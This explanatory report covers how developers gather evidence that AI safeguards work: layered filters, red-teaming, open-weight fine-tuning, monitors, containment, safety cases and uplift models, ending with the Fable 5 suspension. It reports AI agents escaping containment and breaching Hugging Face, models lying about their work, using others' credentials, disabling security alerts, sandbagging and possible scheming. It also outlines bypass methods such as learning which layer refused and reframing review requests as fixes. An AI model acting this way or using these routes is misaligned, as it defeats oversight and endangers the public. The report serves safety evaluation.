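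Layered safeguards can be much easier to beat if an attacker can tell which layer blocked him. Suppose one attack idea in 100 gets past the first layer and one in 100 gets past the second, independently. An attacker who learns only that he was blocked needs about 10,000 ideas before one gets past both. If he knows which layer stopped him, and can combine a solution to one with a solution to the other, he needs about 200. The developer should therefore check whether testers can identify the layer from the wording or timing of a refusal, and should assume that some attackers will work it out.

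OpenAI tested Astra under that assumption. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked it, and OpenAI told them which stage of the safeguards had blocked each request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This is better evidence than a test through the ordinary product, but OpenAI doesn't say how many hours or campaigns the testing involved. In its own searches, OpenAI also had access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, and it found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. OpenAI says it has added mitigations and is still testing them.

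For the biology developer, testing the whole stack means running new campaigns with the bans switched on. Each tester gets the five accounts that the specification allows, and the developer counts how many useful answers he collects before losing the last one. Compared with tests of the separate parts, the developer has to add:

- the number of attacks that get past every layer, with each layer's verdict on each attack;
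- results with one layer switched off at a time, to show how much the others depend on it;
- checks of the connections between layers, such as what users receive while a filter is still deciding, or what happens when the review queue is full;
- attempts to spread one project over several accounts, sessions and products;
- a separate result for each major way of using the model, as GovAI recommends.

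The third item is easy to overlook. In Anthropic's first large test, a deployment fault of this kind caused the apparent universal jailbreak, and a test of the filter alone would have missed it.

A test of the whole stack can't replace tests of the individual layers. If 20 campaigns all fail because one layer stops them, the developer learns nothing about the other layers and won't know how much protection would remain if someone broke that one.

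### When anyone can download the weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model on their own computers. The developer can no longer watch what they do, ban them or decide who may use the model, so evidence about monitoring and access limits doesn't apply to the release. Only protections inside the model remain, and users can change those by fine-tuning the model (training it further on their own examples).

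Developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models after training, a process called "unlearning". In their November 2025 review, Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. One person could probably write that many in a few days, so someone may be able to get dangerous answers within days from a model that refused every such question at release.

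Filtering dangerous material out of the data before training seems to work better. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this protects open-weight models more robustly, and that it may be more effective against complex harms such as weapons development than against simple ones such as offensive text. But developers can't easily find every harmful document in an enormous dataset. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model may acquire dangerous abilities by combining harmless material.

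The safeguard test therefore has to include fine-tuning. Several teams, each with the threat actor's budget, should train the model on 100, then 1,000, then 10,000 examples and measure its dangerous ability each time. They should also give it textbooks and papers, since an attacker can supply the information that filtering removed. The developer can then report how much data, money and skill the teams needed to bring the model's score close to that of a model that never had the safeguard.

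A developer has to set a stricter pass mark when testing safeguards on an open-weight model than on a closed one, because attackers can keep working on the weights for years with methods that don't exist yet.

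## What evidence would support a safeguard against the model itself?

Filters, account bans and access limits protect against people who misuse a model, but a model can also cause harm that nobody asked for. Suppose the biology developer wants to run its model as an agent on the company's own servers, where it would write code, manage experiments and read internal files. The model is now the threat actor. A test that finds no harmful behaviour is then harder to interpret, because the model may act differently than in real use if it detects that it is being tested.

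A monitor that catches 30% of an attacker's conversations can still stop him in time if he needs dozens of answers, but an agent with access to servers might do its damage with a single command. If the agent does something seriously harmful in one task out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it. A company that runs 100,000 tasks a day would see about one such act a day on average.

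### The five claims in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. It may also require a misalignment report for a model rated High in any area if the model can carry out a long operation, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. As with malicious users, the company has to cover each plausible known route to severe harm with "one or more" claims. For misalignment, the claims come from a list of five, and an appendix gives example assessments for each.

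| Claim | What has to be true | Example assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model can't carry out the harm by itself | Tests of the model's ability to act alone over long periods |
| Value alignment | The model applies human values in new situations and shows very few signs of deception or scheming | Red-teamers build situations and requests meant to provoke harmful acts; reports and monitoring of earlier models show no significant failures |
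| Instruction alignment | The model follows even vague instructions, and these rule out the harm | Large-scale use or realistic tests; an attempt to escape a container, or a lie to please the user, counts against the claim |
| Reliable oversight | People and other AI systems notice harmful actions and prevent them | Red-teamers train a hostile agent, or play one, and monitors catch a high share of its harmful acts; flagged actions are blocked, or studies show that reviewers act in time |
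| System architecture | The model lacks the access or permissions it would need | Red-teaming of the protections; "canary evaluations" |

Scheming means that a model pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. In a canary evaluation, the developer tests whether the model can get past a simpler, weaker version of the security controls. If it can't, it probably can't get past the real controls either. If it can, the real controls may still hold, but the developer has lost its safety margin.

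The claims about capability, values and instructions describe the model, while those about oversight and architecture describe what surrounds it. The oversight and architecture claims could therefore be true even if the model were trying to cause harm. This difference matters because OpenAI accepts a single claim as enough for a given route.

### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

Zach Stein-Perlman criticised this part of the framework in his April 2025 review for AI Lab Watch. He argues that behavioural red-teaming can't produce strong evidence that a model isn't scheming, because a model trying to subvert its safeguards could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none would appear in testing but some would after release. He also objects that the framework would accept an unspecified subset of the five claims. He is most worried about the two alignment claims. He thinks oversight and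 architecture could provide good evidence, but without more detail, he expects OpenAI's assessments of them to be deeply flawed.

Kaur's likelihood ratio measures how strong the objection is. Suppose an aligned model always passes a behavioural test and a scheming model passes 98% of the time because it recognises the test. A pass then lowers the odds of scheming by a factor of only 1.02. Repeating the test adds little evidence, since a model that recognises it once will probably recognise it again.

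The objection is weaker for a model that can't recognise tests, or can't behave consistently when it does. It also applies only to test results that show no problem. The blogger thezvi, quoting the Wall Street Journal in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The model was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Developers can therefore use behavioural tests to decide against a release, even if passing them is poor evidence against scheming.

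The claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability has a similar weakness, because a model might deliberately score low on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. To address this, OpenAI suggests using an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging, or assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. If OpenAI discovers that a model can or does undermine safeguards, the case for those safeguards has to hold up despite that. But this rule applies only after the discovery, and a model that is good at undermining safeguards may also be good at hiding it.

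OpenAI has since moved some way towards Stein-Perlman's position. In November 2026, it wrote that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it relies heavily on restricting what models can reach. It now combines several layers of protection and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers some internal uses of models where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. Neither change removes "one or more" from the Preparedness Framework, so a company that followed only its wording could still rely on alignment tests alone.

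### When the model recognises the test

Suppose the developer gives its agent 1,000 test tasks and sees no harmful act. The 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful acts is about 0.3%. If the agent recognised 200 of the tasks as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 800 count, and the bound rises to 0.37%. If it recognised 950, the bound is 5.8%.

Even that correction may be too small. The tasks that offer the best opportunity to do harm, such as an unlocked account with a password left beside it, are often the most artificial. If the agent recognised only those as tests, it might recognise 5% of the tasks, and the other 95% would show little about what it would do with a real opportunity. The developer also misses any recognition that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning. A report should therefore state how often the model mentioned being tested, and give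 a separate figure for the tasks where it could have done serious harm.

A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes a study of metagaming, which is when a model recognises that it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour. Models that did this often respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI suggests that this depends partly on how the model interprets the test's purpose. For example, it might treat a warning in a test as an obstacle it is supposed to overcome. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

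This finding doesn't address Stein-Perlman's point, because it concerns how often models ignore warnings, not whether a model would wait for a rare opportunity. But it does show that a developer can't correct for recognition by subtracting a fixed amount from a test score without knowing whether recognition raised or lowered the score.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue from the same point. For agents, another model simulates the tools' responses. This reduces the artificial cues, but an inconsistent tool response can still reveal the simulation. Newer models are better at detecting such cues, so they may recognise a test that an older model did not.

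Observing real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but the company has to take some risk to do it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. In another case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it thought the instruction covered them. This counts against the claim that the model understands instructions. Nothing about the case suggests scheming, so a test designed to catch deception would probably have missed it.

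OpenAI also uses auditor agents, AI systems that repeatedly change a task to provoke misbehaviour. They have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, and models that invented replacement records without telling the user. Such a search is equivalent to an adaptive attack. It doesn't show how often the failures would happen in normal work, and a search that finds nothing has the same limits as any other clean behavioural result.

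### Assuming that the model is hostile

The developer can test the monitors and the sandbox as if the model were an enemy, so that the result depends much less on whether the model is behaving well during the test. OpenAI suggests having red-teamers train an "arbitrarily adversarial agent" or pretend to be one. The developer can then count the sabotage attempts that the monitor catches before any damage is done, and use that count to estimate how many similar attempts it would miss.

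Human red-teamers may be worse at hacking than the model they are imitating, in which case their failure to break a safeguard is weak evidence that the model couldn't. OpenAI therefore has its strongest models attack its containment. But a secretly misaligned model might also hold back as an attacker, so the developer needs a positive control, such as a sandbox with a known hole that the attacking model isn't told about.

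A developer can also test a monitor on recorded incidents. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the activity from the July 2026 Hugging Face incident with its expanded monitoring. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In a separate incident during a live training run in September, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

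The speed is encouraging, but the two cases can't establish what share of attempts the monitor catches. The replay is one success in one trial, which is compatible with a catch rate as low as 5%. OpenAI also expanded the monitor after the incident being replayed, so it may be unusually good at catching that one. The September case is a real catch under realistic conditions, but it doesn't help estimate the catch rate. As with monitors for misuse, estimating the rate would take many planted attempts, and here the attempts would need to be new to the monitor's builders.

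Containment needs the same treatment. When test agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached real systems in 2026, the companies had relied on containment without checking that it held. If nobody has attacked a sandbox, the specification should list its security as an assumption. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and evaluation, and how the company now continuously uses its strongest models to red-team their boundaries. The testing has to be continuous because a sandbox that held against one model may not hold against the next.

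### Safety documents for training runs

A model can act on its own before anyone decides to release it, so a developer needs some of this evidence during training. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. The company said it wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026).

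The guidelines OpenAI published in September describe what such evidence should include. They cover only reinforcement learning, and not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. Before a run starts or continues, the developer should have a document that covers three things:

- *Alignment training.* People and AI agents review the training tasks and fix those that reward cheating. The developer tracks how often the model recognises tests and sets thresholds that block the run. The automated graders can't see the model's step-by-step reasoning.
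- *Containment.* Red teams repeatedly attack the sandboxes, the infrastructure around them and every service the model could touch, using versions of the model saved during training. The developer keeps records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- *Monitoring.* A live system catches a high share of misaligned actions and sends priority alerts to a person on call. If nobody responds in time, the run pauses automatically.

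The rule about graders protects the other evidence. If training rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless, the model might learn to leave out what a monitor needs to see. The threshold on test recognition carries a similar risk. A company under pressure to restart a run could train the model to stop mentioning tests, and the measured rate would fall even if the model recognised them as often as before.

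The guidelines are also more specific than the Preparedness Framework about who can block a training run. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, 卜 explains that someone from another team writes a dissent, pointing out weaknesses in the argument and independently assessing the risk. The training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the document, and each of them can veto the run. The company should also have a plan to pause every affected run immediately if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the argument.

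A veto is a stronger check than the Safety Advisory Group's advice, but company employees still hold it. thezvi would ideally give a veto to the board and technical staff too. He considers the guidelines a good list to aim for, but not enough to make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count attempted misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard blocked it. That would improve the evidence, because blocked attempts may be the only sign of misalignment when containment works.

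OpenAI has asked outsiders to check part of this evidence. Its agreement with Apollo Research covers four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong tests and red-teaming don't elicit subversion;
- models haven't attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

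Unlike the five claims in the framework, these four support one another. The finding that no model has attempted subversion is weak evidence unless monitors would have detected the reasoning behind an attempt. A behavioural test that finds no problems is more credible if training gave the models no reason to subvert anyone. None of the four covers containment, so they can't show that a model would be unable to do harm if it tried.

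Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which will include the questions they couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

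## How do test results become a claim about risk?

Tests of a safeguard produce hours of effort, catch rates and upper bounds, none of which directly measures harm. Suppose the developer lets its testers keep attacking the biology filter past the 40 hours in the specification, and they find jailbreaks after 80 hours on average. Needing 80 hours will stop nearly all attackers if most give up after a weekend, but it will only delay them by two working weeks if they are willing to spend a year on the project.

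The harm also depends on how many people try, how likely they are to succeed without the model, and how much damage each success does. Red-teamers don't measure any of these. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports on them rarely compare the results with what the same people could do using ordinary tools such as web search.

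### What a safety case contains

A developer can use a safety case to set out the missing steps between test results and a claim about risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and lists later uses in cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "a novice will not get usable instructions from the public chat application". The evidence might be the 20 testing campaigns that failed to break the filter. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Here, the testers were more skilled than a novice and had the same access, so if they failed, a novice should fail too. The assumptions are the conditions the argument depends on, for example that nobody publishes a jailbreak next week. It helps to keep these parts separate because a critic may accept all the evidence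 and still reject the argument.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes between claiming outright that a system is safe and claiming that it is safe only within stated constraints. A case built on safeguards makes the second claim, because everyone involved already accepts that the model is dangerous without them.

### From hours of effort to expected harm

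Clymer and colleagues wrote out a complete safety case for a hypothetical developer of this kind. Its main claim is that the AI model doesn't increase expected harm by more than a set threshold. Three further claims support it:

- The model can add serious risk in only one way, by helping novices along a particular route to harm. The evidence is experts' reading of the capability tests.
- Along that route, the added risk stays below the threshold while the safeguards and the developer's policies are in place.
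- The safeguards stay in place for as long as the model is available.

Most of the effort goes into supporting the second claim, starting with red-teaming. Each tester tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and a grader scores every answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's). This produces a curve for each tester that relates hours spent to the number of requests fulfilled. To measure the effect of bans separately, the developer leaves the testers' accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds the time a second team needed to get around a ban to their recorded time.

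The curves then go into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, a set of equations with these inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Number of attempts a year; an attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks on it | Experts |
| f(t) | Share of attempts in which the attacker gives up after time t | Experts |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Experts |
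| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the AI model | Experts |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with the unprotected AI model | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Number of requests an attacker makes per unit of time with the unprotected model | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | Red-teaming |

In each scenario, the expected harm is R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt. The integral is the average chance that an attempt succeeds, weighted by how long attackers persist. The added risk, or uplift, is U = R_post − R_none, where "post" means the AI model is available with its safeguards.

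The experts don't estimate p_post directly. It comes from the equation p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q). With the unprotected model, an attacker needs time r/Q to make r requests. With the safeguards he needs E(r) longer, and then has the same chance of success. The safeguards therefore reduce harm only by costing him time, which helps because some attackers give up before they get there. (Measures outside the AI company fit into the same equations. A faster vaccine programme, for instance, would lower D.)

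### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people on average. Each attacker works 160 hours a month and needs 20 answers a month from the AI model. A jailbreak takes 80 hours to find, including time lost to bans, and provides ten answers before the developer closes it.

He therefore needs two jailbreaks, or 160 hours of extra work, for every month of progress, so his work takes twice as long. His chance of success after eight months with the safeguarded model is the same as it would have been after four months with the unprotected one.

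| Attacker gives up after | Share of attempts | Success without the AI model | Success with the unprotected model | Success with the safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 2 months | 25% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 4 months | 10% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 8 months | 5% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| Weighted average | | 0.086% | 0.66% | 0.171% |
| Expected deaths a year | | 86 | 660 | 171 |

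The safeguarded model raises expected deaths from 86 to 171 a year, an increase of 85. Without safeguards, the increase would be 574, so the safeguards remove about 85% of the added risk. If the developer had set its threshold at 100 additional deaths a year, the claim would hold.

The first row needs an adjustment that isn't in the published equations. An attacker who gives up after a month has made only two weeks' progress with the safeguarded model, which is too little to succeed. He would do better without the model, so the table uses the 0.01% he would have had anyway.

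If each jailbreak took 240 hours instead of 80, no attacker in the table would gain from using the AI model. Progress would take four times as long, and even an attacker who persisted for eight months would have a 0.4% chance of success with the model and a 1% chance without it. The added risk would be zero, even though the testers had broken the filter every time. In this kind of argument, a safeguard is good enough once evading it takes more time than the model saves.

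### Changing the two least certain inputs

The number of attempts and the attackers' persistence are the hardest inputs to estimate. The next table varies both and holds the red-team result fixed. In the low-persistence case, 80% of attackers last one month, 15% last two, 4% last four and 1% last eight. In the high-persistence case, the corresponding shares are 40%, 30%, 15% and 15%.

| Added deaths a year | 2 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
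|---|---|---|---|
| Low persistence (average 1.3 months) | 5 | 27 | 135 |
| Middle (1.9 months) | 17 | 85 | 425 |
| High persistence (2.8 months) | 40 | 198 | 990 |

With the same filter and the same test result, expected added deaths range from 5 to 990 a year, depending on how many attempts are made and how long attackers persist. Added deaths rise in proportion to the number of attempts. From the top row to the bottom, the average attempt only about doubles in length, but added deaths rise sevenfold. Most of the harm in the middle row comes from the 5% of attackers who keep going for eight months, so an estimate of how long the typical attacker persists is of little use.

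However, the share of the added risk that the safeguards remove varies little, from 89% with low persistence to 83% with high persistence, and it doesn't depend on the number of attempts. With these inputs, the uplift model therefore supports a fairly firm claim about the safeguards' efficacy but only a very weak one about their sufficiency.

A developer can also work backwards from the threshold of 100 deaths to the number of attempts it would take to reach it. That is about 37 a year with low persistence, 12 in the middle case and 5 with high persistence. Experts who can't agree on how many attempts to expect might still agree on whether the number is likely to exceed 12.

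### Do testers' hours stand in for attackers' hours?

Paid testers attack the safeguards to estimate E(r), the only input obtained this way. Clymer and colleagues try to make the estimate cautious. They hire contractors for their skill at evading safeguards, pay them a bonus for results, and drop those who do much worse than the rest. The testers can start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers at particular stages. But the testers can't legally steal an identity or buy a hacked account, so experts have to adjust the estimate.

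These measures support the claim that the testers are better *on average* than novices. But in the example, most of the harm comes from unusually persistent attackers, who may also be better than most at jailbreaking. If those who persist for eight months needed only 40 hours per jailbreak and everyone else needed 80, the added deaths would rise from 85 to about 150.

A test in which nobody breaks the safeguard gives no average time to put into the equations. If the developer had stopped its testers after 40 hours without a jailbreak, it would know only that most attacks take longer than that. It could assume that every jailbreak takes exactly 40 hours, and interpolating between the rows of the first table would then give about 240 added deaths a year, well above the threshold. That assumption would overstate the risk from most attackers and understate it from a few, since 20 campaigns without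 a jailbreak are compatible with up to 14% of campaigns succeeding in under 40 hours.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolating the curves is difficult, and recommend testing continuously after release, perhaps through a bounty. Under their plan, testers can spend months looking for a way around the safeguards, so a measured time would eventually replace the assumed 40 hours.

### When one person does the work for everyone

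The equations treat each attempt as independent, so every attacker has to do the work of evading the safeguard alone. A published universal jailbreak would reduce that work to almost nothing for all of them at once. In the worked example, the added risk would rise from 85 towards 574 deaths a year while the jailbreak kept working.

Clymer and colleagues rely partly on finding new jailbreaks early. Their testers search the internet and black markets as attackers would, and the developer buys a jailbreak if its price falls to what a novice might pay. They also argue that harm would lag behind a jailbreak's publication, because an attack takes months to prepare. To estimate the lag, they simulate a year or more of use in which attackers start at random times and the safeguards suddenly fail completely. Attackers keep their progress and continue at the unprotected pace. In their example, the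 risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that fixes the problem or restricts access within one month acts in time.

The three-month figure depends on example settings, and two of the assumptions behind it look doubtful. The simulation treats the number and timing of attempts as fixed, but news of a working jailbreak could encourage people to try who otherwise wouldn't have. The uplift model also assumes that an attacker wants a fixed number of answers a day and gains little from more. If he could collect everything he needed in one weekend, he would still have the answers after the jailbreak was closed a month later.

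Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question. For biology, the whole argument therefore depends on whether a novice needs help over months. Testing the filter by attacking it cannot establish this, however extensive the testing.

### Can anyone estimate the number of attempts?

Experts estimating the risk of cyberattacks can consult decades of breach reports and vulnerability databases. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds nine risk models that break attacks into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm they do. Its estimates come from a Delphi study, in which experts revise their answers after seeing one another's, and from language models simulating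 experts. The simulated experts cost little to use, but they can't provide facts about attackers that nobody has recorded.

Biology has no comparable record of attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the base rate of attempted sophisticated modern bioattacks at "effectively zero", so experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened.

The most detailed attempt to turn test results into a claim about risk is *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report on lone attackers who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti multiplies six quantities, including the number of people with relevant training, the share of them who could make a virus, and the share who would try in a given year. He estimates that about 0.3 in a million biologists with a laboratory doctorate would try in a given year.

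Righetti then supposes that AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise an influenza virus, helps attackers plan the operation, and has no safeguards. His estimate of the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The 90% interval for the second figure is 0.15% to 13%, and the interval for expected deaths is 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. The experts' median was 0.1% and the forecasters' was 0.6%. This shows that the estimates don't reflect only one man's judgment. But the reviewers had read his analysis and had no more attacks to learn from than he did, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 11 independent measurements would be.

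Righetti also lets AI change the number of attempts. In his scenario, the share of capable graduates who try doubles, whereas Clymer and colleagues assume the same number of attempts with or without the model. If, in the worked example, 10 people a year would try without the model and 20 would try once it was on sale, the expected deaths with safeguards would be 342 instead of 171, and the model would add 256 deaths instead of 85. The result would change from a pass to a clear failure, even though the filter stayed the same.

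Reports of real misuse don't settle the matter either. Anthropic (2026) reports disrupting biological misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, but it chose its cases because they were notable or new. A company's records also leave out attackers it didn't notice, and people who broke its rules without working on a weapon don't count as "attempts" in the equations.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They suggest cautious inputs but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies for no reason. Their argument reasonably supports using the calculation to compare two filters or to find out which input matters most. It doesn't justify releasing an AI model because the result was 85 and the threshold was 100. Expert estimates of the number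 of attempts are too imprecise to support that distinction, so a developer should release only if the result stays below the threshold across the whole range of estimates that informed people consider plausible.

### The argument in words

Companies mostly state risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates the risk that the company's models contribute to a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It gives no figures for the number of attackers, their chance of success or the expected harm.

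The reasoning has much the same structure as the equations. Anthropic keeps its 2025 assumption that a non-expert would need sustained help, and still worries most about universal jailbreaks that anyone can find online. It had learned of no such public jailbreak that worked against its upgraded filters since May 2025. Outside red-teamers and participants in its bounty programme had found private ones. The programme pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and averages more than 100 active participants a month. Anthropic had fixed all but the latest of these private jailbreaks, but more slowly than it had hoped. In most cases, limited testing suggested that the jailbreaks made the model's answers worse.

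Anthropic then considers seven other ways an attacker could get sustained help, one of which it redacts. It judges most of the other six unlikely or very difficult, but it doesn't estimate the chance that at least one of the seven would work. If each had an independent 5% chance of working, that chance would be about 30%.

One route is to abuse an exemption from the filters, which Anthropic calls unlikely but not implausible. A single life sciences company can use up to 10,000 of these exemptions. In the uplift model, someone who gains control of an exempt account can evade the safeguards with almost no effort. To use the model, Anthropic would have had to estimate how many attackers could gain that control, whereas in a verbal argument it can simply call the abuse unlikely.

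A rating such as "very low" also leaves the size of the risk unclear. One reader may take it to mean one chance in a thousand a year, while another may take it to mean one in a million. If a developer expected 50 attempts a year and later raised that estimate to 100, its expected harm would double, but its rating might stay the same. Outsiders can still examine the reasoning behind a rating. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed a different section of the February report, on automated research, and Anthropic gave it additional non-public material for the review.

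An argument in words can include facts that a formula leaves out. Anthropic notes that buying a jailbreak on the black market would expose an attacker to detection, and that the seller would have to keep it from everyone who might claim the bounty. The uplift model counts only the attacker's time. It can also make guesses look like measurements, since a reader who sees "85 deaths a year" can't tell that six of the seven inputs came from experts. Righetti recommends using both methods, the qualitative one for detail and the quantitative one to show how uncertain the experts are and where they disagree.

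Neither method protects against a mistake about whether the safeguards are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biology filters were not running on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026, a period that includes the publication of the "very low" rating. The February report described regular tests that the filters blocked the same content on several platforms, but Anthropic hadn't yet noticed the gap. According to a commentary on the company's next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for these weapons after finding the gap, though to no higher than "low".

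A calculation would also have missed the gap in the biology filter, which the developer never turned on for some of its users. The third supporting claim in Clymer and colleagues' safety case is that the safeguards stay in place. Their evidence is the developer's own policies and the judgement that no outsider seems both able and motivated to remove the safeguards. Neither shows whether a filter was turned on for every user. To support that claim, the developer with the biology filter should regularly send test requests through every route to the model, including its contractors' accounts, and record which ones the filter blocks.

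## What should happen to the claim when someone finds a bypass?

A week after the developer releases its model behind the biology filter, a researcher sends in a prompt that gets past the filter. The 20 clean campaigns are still evidence, but the developer has to decide whether its claim is now false, true only in a narrower form, or unaffected. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about this question for a model called Claude Fable 5, and the public lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

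### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Everyone else could use Fable 5, which came with filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous cyber requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the American and British governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic says it warned at the launch that narrower bypasses were possible and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually.

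Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, then reported a bypass. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm, for her opinion of the report, which she describes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues, but it fixed the code when they asked for that instead. With several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

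The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to three senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. On 12 June, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, even if they lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

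Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity.

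### What the bypass was evidence of

According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), the government claimed that the bypass gave Fable the capabilities of Mythos. The government never published its technical case. Anthropic says the order didn't detail the security concern behind it, and that by 12 June officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That explains why a bypass might matter, but it isn't evidence of how much capability this one exposed.

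The White House adviser David Sacks gave a fuller account on social media, which Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) summarises. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls.

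Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed nothing special. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. These comparisons come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter, which gives Anthropic's argument some independent support. But Moussouris, who also signed the letter, writes that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report, and Anthropic had chosen her to read it.

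Moussouris doesn't consider the technique a bypass, because defenders need a model that can fix flaws and check the fixes. Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could find weaknesses the same way. Both are right, so a developer can't tell from the request alone whether the safeguard failed.

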